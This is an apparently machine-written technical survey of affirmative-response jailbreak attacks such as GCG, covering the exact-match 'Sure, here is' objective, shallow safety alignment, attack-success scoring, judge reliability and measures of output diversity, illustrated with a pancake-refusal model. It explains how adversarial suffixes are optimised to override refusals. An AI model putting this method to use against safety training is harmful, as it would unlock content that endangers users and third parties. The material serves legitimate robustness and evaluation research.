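# Output diversity and rigidity in affirmative-response attacks on language models

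## How affirmative-response attacks work and how their success is scored

An affirmative-response attack tries to get a safety-trained language model to answer a request its developers want it to refuse. A computer search tries additions to the prompt and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its reply with a fixed agreeing phrase, such as "Sure, here is". Researchers use these attacks to test how well safety training holds. The replies tend to resemble one another, and some contain no real answer. Rigidity is the degree to which a model's replies under attack share one wording or a few. Output diversity is how much the wording or meaning varies among replies to the same request. Measurements of both depend partly on what the search maximises and partly on what the testers count as a success.

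The published work tests these attacks on dangerous requests, but a harmless example, a model instructed to refuse pancake recipes, shows the mechanics just as well.

### A model as a distribution over replies

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply $Y$ to a prompt $q$ as a product over its tokens:

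$$P(Y \mid q) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the earlier tokens in the reply. The model therefore defines a distribution over possible replies to a prompt, not a single reply. Because every token depends on the ones before it, the opening strongly affects the rest of the reply. For example, the pancake model might assign 95% probability to "Sorry" as its first token and 1% to "Sure". Nearly every likely continuation after "Sorry" is a refusal, while the likely continuations after "Sure, here is a pancake" are mostly recipes.

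Safety training shifts this distribution towards refusal. In many models it does so mainly at the start of the reply, a pattern that *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) called shallow safety alignment. One piece of evidence there is that merely making refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training brought it to a similar level of safety as a trained one. Another comes from comparing a safety-trained model with its base model, position by position. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formula for that comparison, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

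$$d(k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\left( p_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x_j, y_{j,<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_j, y_{j,<k}) \right)$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety-trained model and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the base model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities for the token at position $k$, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The formula averages this divergence over $n$ pairs of a prompt $x_j$ and a reply $y_j$. Under shallow alignment, the average is high for the first few positions and low afterwards. Once the pancake model has written "Sure, here is a pancake", it predicts nearly the same next words as a model that never learned to refuse.

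Newer training methods try to change this. *SAVeR²* reports a divergence that stays high through the whole reply on safety prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current models as shallow, moves the divergence into an assessment that the model writes before it commits to answering or refusing. Both papers report on their own methods. A high divergence late in the reply shows only that training changed something there, so whether an attack would fail has to be measured separately.

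### The affirmative objective

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) automated an attack on the opening of the reply a year before the work on shallow alignment. Its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and adds text after it. GCG chooses this text with the help of the model's gradients, which estimate how changes to the input would change a loss. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, but in the paper's experiments, text optimised on open models often worked on commercial models too.

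The loss is what matters for the replies. Let $x$ be the full prompt, added text included, and let $s^{\star}$ be the target opening, the fixed agreeing phrase, with $H$ tokens. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(s^{\star} \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(s^{\star}_i \mid x, s^{\star}_{<i})$$

Making this loss small means making the target opening probable, and this goal is called the affirmative objective. The loss is an exact-match loss, so making a paraphrase more probable does not reduce it. Suppose the target opening is "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". If the model starts a reply that way once in ten thousand times, the loss is about 9.2 (using natural logarithms). If the attack raises the probability to one half, the loss falls to about 0.7. But if the added text makes the model almost certain to begin "Of course, start with flour and milk", the loss goes up, even though the user is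 now getting the recipe. The loss does not depend on anything after the target opening.

Affirmative-response attacks target only the opening of the answer. Zou and colleagues considered targeting the entire harmful answer but rejected this for two reasons. A request usually has many acceptable answers, some of them more natural for the model than the one an attacker writes down, and a full answer fits only one request, whereas they wanted text that works across many. An agreeing start avoids most of these problems. Their intuition was that a model whose most likely beginning is agreement will probably go on to answer, and they describe it as switching into a kind of "mode". Later findings on shallow alignment offer a mechanism for this, since they place most of the effect of safety training in exactly the tokens that the attack replaces.

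The second design choice was to have the target repeat the request. Earlier work on models that take images had found that targeting the first token alone was often enough. With text, Zou and colleagues noticed that the added text could also make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject, say by asking for a joke instead. A target that continues with "here is a pancake recipe" prevents this by tying the opening of the reply to the requested topic, but it doesn't ensure that the reply answers the request.

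Optimising a text to produce the agreeing opening also worked far better than simply asking for it. Against the early 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an instruction to start with the agreeing phrase succeeded on 5.7% and 13.1% of requests, respectively. Optimised texts succeeded on 86.6% and 46.9%, counting a request as a success if any of several texts worked. These figures don't show how robust current models are.

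### Greedy replies, sampled replies and success rates

Testing an attack requires generating text from the model's probability distribution. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at every step, so the reply is always the same. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that under attack, the pancake model gives "Sorry" a 60% probability and "Sure" a 40% probability as the first token. Its greedy reply always begins with "Sorry", but about 40% of its sampled replies begin with "Sure".

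The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which a judge, a model that scores whether a reply answers the harmful request, counts the attack as successful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compute it on greedy replies, and Beyer and colleagues describe a single greedy reply as the usual basis for reported rates. When testers draw $k$ replies per request, they can report ASR@k, the share of requests for which at least one of the $k$ succeeds. With $N$ requests, replies $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{ik}$ to request $i$, and a judge $h$ that returns a harm score from 0 to 1,

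$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j \le k} h(y_{ij}) > \tau\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the score above which a reply counts, 0.5 in the experiments of Beyer and colleagues. Adding replies can raise this number but never lower it, so rates with different $k$ are not comparable. The original GCG results already mix the two kinds. For Google's PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues checked eight sampled replies and counted a success if any of them complied, while they set the ChatGPT and Claude models to give deterministic replies.

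Two sets of requests recur in this literature:

- AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that combine text with an image.

### Three ways to decide whether an attack worked

The simplest test looks for refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. A tester can instead check whether the reply starts with the affirmative phrase, or have a judge assess the whole reply. The pancake model shows how much the scores from these methods can differ. The last column assumes a judge that makes no mistakes.

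| Reply to a request for a pancake recipe | Refusal matching | Opening matching | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't share pancake recipes." | failure | failure | failure |
| "Sure, here is a pancake recipe:" and nothing more | success | success | failure |
| "Pancakes are a popular breakfast in many countries." | success | failure | failure |
| A full recipe that starts "Whisk flour, milk and eggs" | success | failure | success |
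| A full recipe that starts "Sorry for the wait!" | failure | failure | success |

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses refusal matching as its primary metric, with a list of 30 phrases, and also reports a judge's verdicts. Matching is appealing at that scale because it scores about 215,000 replies instantly and for free. But the result can depend on things unrelated to safety. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens the model generates could shift a success rate based on substring matching by up to 30%.

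Refusal matching agrees poorly with human labels. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six scoring methods on 300 replies and found that refusal matching agreed with the majority of three experts 56.0% of the time. It counted as jailbreaks 64.2% of the replies that the experts had marked as unsuccessful. However, a third of the 300 examples came from a set of harmless requests, which a model should answer but where refusal matching counts any answer as a jailbreak. The published percentages imply roughly 122 false positives, up to 100 of which could come from those harmless examples, so the error rate on replies to actual attacks may be much lower than 64%.

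Opening matching is the scoring method closest to the affirmative objective, since it checks whether the reply begins with the words that the search tried to make likely. Zou and colleagues used a similar but stricter test for AdvBench's harmful strings, in which the model had to output the exact target. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models from 2023. Such matching is a fair test of control over the output but a poor test of whether a request got an answer. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) notes that the presence of "sure" or "sorry" in a reply does not establish whether the attack succeeded.

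Having a judge read the reply helps, but judges define success differently. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply if the model clearly tried to fulfil the request, even if the result is wrong, because they want to measure the safety training rather than the model's skill. Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to catch replies that appear to comply but contain nothing useful, and found that earlier scoring methods significantly overstated success compared with human judgement. Their evaluator gives refusals zero and rates all other replies for how specific and convincing they are. If the request were for a pancake recipe, "Mix the ingredients and fry" would probably count as an attempt but score low for specificity.

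*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), the most recent side-by-side comparison, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. On the set that includes refusals, JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, did best, matching the human labels 92.3% of the time; StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The hard cases are replies that neither refuse nor properly answer. On the set that leaves out refusals, the JailbreakBench judging prompt had a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the replies it marked as successes were not.

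Other audits are less encouraging. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, recognised between 6% and 65% of the replies that humans had marked as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% but also flagged too many replies as harmful. Some of the chat models' misses may be refusals to judge. Chao and colleagues had to write a new prompt for Llama-3-70B because it often refused their earlier one, and Mu chose an uncensored model for the same reason. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, reports that judges can perform near chance on the outputs of attacked models. It suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, so that an ASR of 80% becomes 64% at a precision of 0.8. This corrects for false successes but not for missed ones, and precision varies with the share of real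 successes in the replies.

### Refusal matching against a judge on GCG

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attack in two ways. They ran GCG on three open models, using AdvBench and a set of harmful coding requests that GPT-4o wrote, and repeated each attack ten times. Their "prefix-based" score counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase, whether or not it began with the target opening. For the semantic score, GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful.

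| Model | AdvBench, refusal matching | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding requests, refusal matching | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | no score | 4.0% | no score | 12.3% |

When GPT-4o does the scoring instead of refusal matching, the success rate on AdvBench drops by about a third for Qwen and by over 40% for Llama. On the coding requests, Llama's drop is only about a fifth. Because the gap depends on the model and the requests, no standard correction can convert an old refusal-matching figure into a judged one. Refusal matching was abandoned for GPT-OSS-20B because the model's reasoning text rarely contains the usual refusal phrases.

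Tan and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but their evidence seems weak. Their three models come from different developers, one writes out its reasoning before answering, and they ran the attack with little compute. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found no link between size and robustness within model families between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The comparison of scoring methods avoids this problem because both scores apply to the same attacks on the same model, although GPT-4o can also misjudge responses.

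The choice of score can affect which attack looks better. Tan and colleagues tried a variant of GCG with more randomness in the search. On Llama-3.2-1B, its better configuration raised the refusal-matching score from 68.7% to 73.6% but lowered the GPT-4o score from 39.9% to 37.8%. Both changes are within the run-to-run variation, so the variant may perform no differently from GCG, but a paper that reported only refusal matching could have presented it as an improvement.

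## What output diversity means and how it is measured

Ten copies of one pancake recipe and ten different pancake recipes give the same ASR@10, because one success per request is enough. Success rates therefore don't measure rigidity, which needs a separate score. Many such scores exist, most of them from research on chatbots and text generation. Before choosing one, a tester has to decide which texts to compare, because papers use "diversity" to mean at least four different things.

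### Four things that papers call diversity

The only direct test of rigidity is how much a model's replies to one attacked prompt vary. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives a general definition that applies here, which is to hold the input fixed, sample a set of replies and score how diverse the set is. A system's overall score is the average over many inputs. For the pancake model, the input is the recipe request with the attack's text added, and the set might be 100 sampled replies.

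Other papers measure variety among replies to different requests. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) wanted to stop chatbots from answering everything with phrases like "I don't know". When they trained a standard model on film subtitles, four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies. They wanted one interesting reply per message, so they compared replies across messages. A model can score well on this comparison and still be rigid. If it has one fixed recipe for each of 100 dishes, its 100 replies all differ, but it gives the same pancake recipe every time. Some work on attacks also compares replies across requests, for example in the diversity scores that Huang, Hu and colleagues report in *NonTextual Target Attack*.

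Diversity can also refer to the attacking prompts. A team testing a model may want many different attacks, but a program that writes them can end up repeating one that works. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that added two measures of text similarity to a model's training so that it would generate more varied test cases. However, differently worded attacks can still all produce the same output.

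Variety in the search is the hardest case to classify. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) adds a "diversity loss" to a search for affirmative-response attacks, to move a stalled search away from a narrow set of similar failed replies. The search judges each candidate prompt on a single greedy reply, so it can end with a prompt that avoids all the earlier failures and still produces the same recipe every time. Because the failures are replies, the loss is easy to mistake for one that makes the replies to a prompt more varied. Only repeated sampling of the finished prompt could show whether it also has that effect.

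### Entropy and the effective number of openings

For a set of replies to one prompt, the simplest thing to measure is how they begin. If the model under attack uses opening $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy of its openings is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. It is zero when one opening has all the probability and highest when all openings are equally likely. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the effective number of openings, which is the number of equally likely openings that would have the same entropy.

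Suppose the pancake model under attack can begin its response in four ways: "Sure, here is", "Of course", "Absolutely" and "To make pancakes". The table compares a case where all four openings are equally likely with one where the first has almost all of the probability.

| | 0.25 each | 0.97 and three times 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different openings | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy | 1.39 nats | 0.17 nats |
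| Effective number, $e^H$ | 4 | about 1.2 |
| Effective number, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 4 | about 1.06 |

A plain count does not distinguish the two cases. The last row is a variant that gives more weight to common openings. All three ways of counting belong to one family, the Rényi entropies, in which a number called the order sets how much rare items matter. The plain count corresponds to order 0, ordinary entropy to order 1 and the last row to order 2.

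The choice of entropy order can reverse a finding. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compares texts from the start of a self-training process with texts from its ninth generation. At one sampling setting, the order-0 entropy fell by 0.81 bits while the order-2 entropy rose by 0.94 bits, and each change had the same sign in all five repetitions. The later texts covered a smaller range but were spread more evenly over it. For rigidity, orders 1 and 2 seem more useful than a count of distinct outputs, since a model that departs from its usual opening once in a hundred replies is still rigid.

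Opening entropy does not measure variation after the opening. All four openings could lead into the same recipe, and "Sure, here is" could lead into a hundred different ones. It also counts "Of course" as being as different from "Absolutely" as from "Sorry", and its value depends on where the tester decides the opening ends.

On an open model, a tester can compute the probabilities of chosen openings directly. Otherwise the tester has to estimate them from samples, and small samples often miss rare openings. In the lopsided case, where the dominant opening has a 97% probability, ten replies all share that opening about 74% of the time ($0.97^{10}$), and a hundred replies all share it about 5% of the time.

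### Overlap in wording

Many papers compare whole replies by counting the sequences of words, or n-grams, that they share. Li and colleagues introduced two such scores, distinct-1 and distinct-2. Distinct-1 is the number of different single words divided by the total number of words generated, and distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the same total. Ten identical recipes score low because the later copies add to the total without adding new words or sequences.

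Distinct-n depends on wording alone. "Mix flour, milk and eggs" and "Combine eggs, flour and milk" have no two-word sequence in common, so distinct-2 scores them as completely different, although they mean the same thing. In an example from Tevet and Berant, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes, and the answers "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" differ in form but not in content. Tevet and Berant also asked people to write sets of replies in varied words, with either high or low variety of content, and distinct-n failed to separate the two kinds.

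Self-BLEU compares each text with the others in its set. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed it to detect text generators that had collapsed to a few outputs. It reuses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula for a set $S$ of generated texts:

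$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s, S \setminus \{s\})$$

Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others as references, and a high value means low diversity. Like distinct-n, it misses paraphrases. It also depends on the number of texts, because a larger set offers more chances to find a matching phrase. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the original paper left this number unclear, and uses 1,000 sentences for its own results. The way the texts are split can also change the result. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Self-BLEU showed no consistent change when the texts were split at line breaks, but it fell in all five repetitions when the same texts were split into blocks of 50 tokens.

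### Spread and clusters in meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Comparing embeddings instead of words gives paraphrases some credit for being alike. Tevet and Berant show how to turn any similarity score for two texts into a diversity score for a set of $n$ replies, by averaging over all pairs and reversing the sign:

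$$m(S) = -\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i > j} \text{sim}(s_i, s_j)$$

With embeddings, the similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers.

The average distance between pairs of replies can hide how the replies group together. Suppose ten replies consist of five copies of a recipe for thin pancakes and five copies of a recipe for thick ones, with a distance of 1 between the two recipes. Of the 45 pairs, 25 join different recipes, so the average distance is 0.56. Ten different recipes that are all 0.56 apart have the same average.

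Other measures are sensitive to such groups. Chamfer distance averages how far each reply is from its nearest neighbour, which gives 0 for the two recipes and 0.56 for the ten. But it is also 0 for five pairs of duplicates, which contain five different recipes. The Vendi Score is closer to the effective number of openings. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of replies, divided by the number of replies, and takes the entropy of that table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

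$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Ten identical replies score 1, ten replies with nothing in common score 10, and the two pancake recipes score 2 if their similarity is zero.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 diversity measures on sets of sentences that models had written from a few given words. It checked how often each measure matched GPT-4o's judgment of which of two sets was more diverse. On one dataset, with sentences from GPT-4-turbo, a version of Self-BLEU matched GPT-4o 48.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Distinct-4 reached 64.0%, and the best embedding-based version of the Vendi Score reached 80.7%. On another dataset, embeddings made little difference, and all 12 measures scored between 74% and 77%.

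The same experiments confirm the weakness of Chamfer distance. When the researchers replaced half of each set with paraphrases of the other half, leaving two ideas per set, the Chamfer score fell from 20.1 to 3.1. Sets with one sentence, two paraphrases of it and one unrelated sentence also contained two ideas, but scored 9.5.

GPT-4o's ratings are a stand-in for human judgement. They matched human choices 80.6% of the time on 70 pairs of sets, and the five human judges agreed with one another only moderately. Embeddings can show that two replies to an attack are close in meaning, but not that either one answers the request. For example, "Here is a pancake recipe" followed by nothing may have an embedding close to that of a full recipe.

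### Divergence from the model's normal replies

A model may give similar answers even without an attack, so a low diversity score does not prove that the attack made it rigid. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites earlier research that found less diverse outputs in models trained on human feedback than in models with only supervised fine-tuning. A tester therefore needs to know how the model replies without the attack.

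The normal reply to a forbidden request is a refusal, which makes a poor reference, since any attack that works will move the model away from it. A better one for the pancake case is how the same model answers when nobody has told it to refuse. If $p$ is the distribution of openings under attack and $q$ is the normal one, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

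If the model normally uses its four openings equally often and the attack raises one to 97%, the divergence is 1.39 − 0.17, or about 1.22 nats. But if the model normally uses one opening 97% of the time and still does so under attack, the divergence is 0, although the replies are as rigid as in the first case.

Divergence therefore measures change, not diversity, and it can rise whether replies become more or less varied. Tevet and Berant make a similar point about perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a reference set of texts. A chatbot that always answers "I don't know" has infinite perplexity if the reference set contains any other reply. A model that picks every word at random also scores very badly, even though its output is as diverse as possible. Divergence is useful alongside a diversity score because it helps separate rigidity that the attack caused from rigidity that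 was already there.

### How length and incoherence distort the scores

Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words so that distinct-n would not favour long sentences. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that distinct-n tends to give longer texts lower scores, so the correction goes too far. A longer text has to reuse common words, so the ratio falls even when the writing is no more repetitive.

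Their alternative divides the number of different words $N$ by the number to expect from random drawing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) states it for a text of $C$ words and a vocabulary of $V$ words:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 100 random draws yield about 95 different words and 1,000 draws yield about 632. Distinct-1 falls from 0.95 to 0.63 because of length alone, while the corrected score stays at 1. Real texts use some words far more than others, so the correction is only approximate for them.

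*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows how text length affects diversity scores. It scores a set of news articles by adding up distinct-n for sequences of one to four words. The full articles, which averaged 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences alone scored 3.04. Across the paper's comparisons, scores based on the share of distinct words depended strongly on length, while Self-BLEU depended on it only weakly. The paper concludes that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable.

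Cutting all texts to the same length is a crude way to correct for length, and short excerpts exaggerate rigidity in affirmative-response attacks. The attack tries to control the opening of the reply, which makes up a large share of a short excerpt, such as the first 50 words. Scoring the opening separately from a fixed length of later text avoids this problem.

Incoherent text can also raise diversity scores, since nonsense rarely repeats itself. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, the average score rose on all 12 measures. The increases were small for measures based on embeddings, but sentences that were grammatical and made no sense raised the average distance between embeddings from 26.8 to 42.0. Embedding measures agreed well with GPT-4o when both sets in a pair were of low quality, but the researchers never paired a good set with a bad one in that test.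 Comparing an attack that produces recipes with one that produces rambling would require such a pairing.

Human raters have the opposite bias. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that people rated sets of varied but low-quality replies as less diverse and struggled with sets of more than ten.

### How pooling distorts the scores

Pooling replies to different requests makes a rigid model look diverse. For the model with one fixed recipe for each of 100 dishes, the entropy of replies to any one request is 0, but the entropy of the pooled replies is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, which corresponds to 100 effective replies. The target openings add to this effect because they usually repeat the request. One reply starts with "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" and another with "Sure, here is a waffle recipe", so pooling adds variety in wording that comes only from the requests.

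Mixing failed attacks with successful ones causes a subtler error. If a share $s$ of the replies to a request succeeds, the entropy of all its replies is

$$H = H_{\text{mix}}(s) + s\,H_{\text{success}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{failure}}$$

where $H_{\text{mix}}(s) = -s \ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$ comes only from the mixture of the two groups. Suppose that half the replies are one fixed recipe and half are one fixed refusal. The total is 0.69 nats, or two effective replies, although each group is completely rigid. If a stronger attack then makes the model produce the recipe every time, the entropy falls to 0. That looks like a trade-off between success and diversity, but all that happened is that the refusals disappeared.

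Entropy over all replies can also understate the diversity of the successful ones. If 90% of replies are the same refusal and the rest are split evenly among four recipes, the total entropy is 0.46 nats, or about 1.6 effective replies, although the successful replies alone have four.

Research on reasoning problems offers a precedent for separating the groups. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts the different answers a model gives to each question and reports unsolved questions separately. Models trained by reinforcement learning gave less varied answers on average over all questions, and even less varied answers on the questions they had not solved.

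### Measuring diversity among successful replies

These problems largely determine what a sound measurement looks like. A tester samples many replies to each attacked prompt, keeps the ones that a judge counts as successful, scores the diversity of each request's successes separately, and only then averages. In the notation used earlier for ASR@k, with judge $h$ and threshold $\tau$,

$$D = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} m(S_i), \qquad S_i = \{\, y_{ij} : h(y_{ij}) > \tau \,\}$$

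Here $m$ is any of the diversity measures, and $R$ is the set of requests with enough successful replies to score. Measuring diversity requires at least two successful replies per request, and usually many more, so a single greedy reply is not enough. If an attack succeeds on 10% of samples, collecting 30 successes for one request takes about 300 samples.

To compare two attacks, the tester should score the same number of successes from each, since distinct-n tends to fall and Self-BLEU tends to rise as a set grows. The sampling settings must also match. Tevet and Berant found that settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, mostly change the form of replies and not their content. A higher temperature could therefore make an attack look less rigid when the model is still giving the same recipe in different words.

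When the score covers only successes, requests on which an attack rarely works drop out of $R$, so two attacks may be scored on different requests. Comparing them only on requests that remain in $R$ for both solves this, but it favours easy requests, and readers need to know how many were left out. The judge's mistakes also affect the score. Remarks about breakfast that are wrongly counted as pancake recipes make the set look more varied than it is, while a judge that recognises only recipes with numbered steps would make it look less varied.

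## Why matching one opening makes outputs repetitive

The exact-match loss measures the probability of only one opening, while diverse output requires a model to spread its probability over many. The probabilities of all possible openings add up to one, so a search that keeps lowering the loss must eventually make every other opening unlikely, including those that lead to the same answer. Some repetition therefore follows mathematically from the affirmative objective. It is less clear how much of the repetition in real attacks comes from this objective, since greedy decoding and ordinary post-training also make replies alike.

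### From one credited string to zero entropy

Cut every possible reply after as many tokens as the target opening has, so that each reply has exactly one opening. Let $p$ be the probability of the target opening, $a$ the total probability of all other openings that comply with the request, and $r$ the probability of everything else, which is mostly refusals. The three add up to one, so

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p = -\ln(1 - a - r)$$

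In this form, $a$ and $r$ are interchangeable, so the loss penalizes a paraphrase of the target opening as much as a refusal. Moving ten percentage points of probability to the target opening lowers the loss by the same amount whether they come from "Of course, here is how to make pancakes" or from "Sorry".

The same thing happens at each token. The model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a non-target token's score equals that token's probability. The loss therefore pushes down hardest on the score of the most likely alternative, whether that is a refusal such as "Sorry" or another compliant opening such as "Of course".

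The loss reaches its minimum of zero only when $a$ and $r$ are both zero. The target opening then has probability one, so the entropy of the openings is zero and the effective number of openings is one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) states the same result for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies with the same kind of loss. If each prompt has one target reply and the model can produce any distribution, the optimum gives that reply a probability of one.

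Training can get close to the limit of zero entropy. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values, always using one side's answer as the target. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out test questions. An attacker has much less control because the attack changes only the prompt, not the model's weights, so the search may never get near zero entropy.

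How near it must get before repetition becomes unavoidable is easy to calculate. If there are $m$ other possible openings, the entropy is highest when they share the remaining probability equally, which gives

$$H_{\max} = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln m$$

The table uses $m = 1{,}000$.

| Probability of the target opening | Exact-match loss | Highest possible entropy | Highest effective number of openings |
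|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 nats | 5.45 nats | 232 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 nats | 3.44 nats | 31 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 nats | 1.02 nats | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 nats | 0.13 nats | 1.1 |

The loss forces outputs to be highly uniform only when the target opening is nearly certain. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) describes one example as almost ideal by the standard of the affirmative objective, yet GCG gave the target opening a probability of just over 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B. The remaining 40% or so could be spread widely enough to allow up to about 31 effective openings, or it could all go to a single refusal.

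### Two prompts for a pancake recipe

Well before that point, the loss can steer a search away from prompts that produce more varied compliance. Suppose the search compares two versions of the text it adds to the pancake request. With prompt A, the model either uses the target opening or refuses. With prompt B, it rarely uses the target opening but often complies in other words. The table represents these other replies as four openings, each with a probability of 0.15.

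| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Target opening | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Other compliant openings | 0 | 0.60 |
| Refusals | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Exact-match loss | 1.20 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Chance of a compliant opening | 30% | 65% |
| Effective number of compliant openings | 1 | 4.7 |

The search keeps prompt A, even though prompt B makes the model comply more than twice as often and in more ways. It would even keep a prompt that produced the target opening 6% of the time and a refusal the other 94%, because that prompt's loss is 2.81 nats.

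The example proves that the loss can rank prompts this way, but it doesn't show that searches often face such a choice. Starting from prompt B, a search could raise the target opening's probability from 0.05 to 0.40 by replacing only refusals. Every reply would then comply, with 4.5 effective openings, almost as many as before. After that, any further gain would have to come from other compliant openings. If the model starts out with one stock refusal, the entropy of all its openings rises during the first part of a successful attack, because compliant openings appear alongside the refusal.

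A prompt also can't change the probability of each opening independently. If an agreeing start does switch the model into a mode of answering, as Zou and colleagues supposed, text that makes "Sure" more likely will usually make "Of course" more likely too, and prompts as lopsided as A may be rare. The algebra can't settle this, so answering it requires looking at what models write under attack.

### Recital of the target opening

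Beyer and colleagues used GCG to compare replies under the affirmative objective with replies under an entropy objective, which rewards variety in the first token instead of a particular phrase. For each of three open models, they show one highly harmful reply per objective, next to the model's reply to a harmless request with similar phrasing. They describe the replies under the affirmative objective as reciting the target opening word for word. The replies under the entropy objective were closer to how the model normally writes.

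The replies' openings support this. On a Llama 2 model with extra safety training, the reply under the affirmative objective began with the target's "Sure", while the replies under the entropy objective and to the harmless request both began with "Of course". In the latter two conditions, which gave the more natural replies, Gemma 3 1B started in the middle of a scene with no agreeing phrase, and Llama 3.1 8B started with a title.

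The Llama 3.1 case is the most telling because of a mistake in HarmBench, where the target opening for that request named a different task from the request itself. The reply under the affirmative objective took up the target's task, in nearly the same words as the target. So the opening came from the attacker's phrase rather than from the request or the model's habits.

How far recital takes a model from its normal wording depends on how often the model would use the target opening anyway. If $q$ is the model's normal distribution of openings and the attack makes the target opening $s^{\star}$ certain, the divergence from normal is

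$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = -\ln q(s^{\star})$$

An opening's negative log-probability is 4.6 nats if the model normally uses it 1% of the time, but only 0.1 nats if the model uses it 90% of the time. Beyer and colleagues note that the usual target, "Sure, here's" followed by a rephrasing of the request, is unusual for many modern models, which puts it closer to the 1% case.

The comparison supports the claim that the affirmative objective can impose its own wording. Target openings for different requests share a template, so a model that recites them also starts its replies to different requests alike. The examples don't measure how much ten replies to one prompt differ, because they include only one reply per objective and model, chosen from the most harmful ones. Wording close to the model's normal style can also be rigid.

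### What a fixed opening does to the rest of the reply

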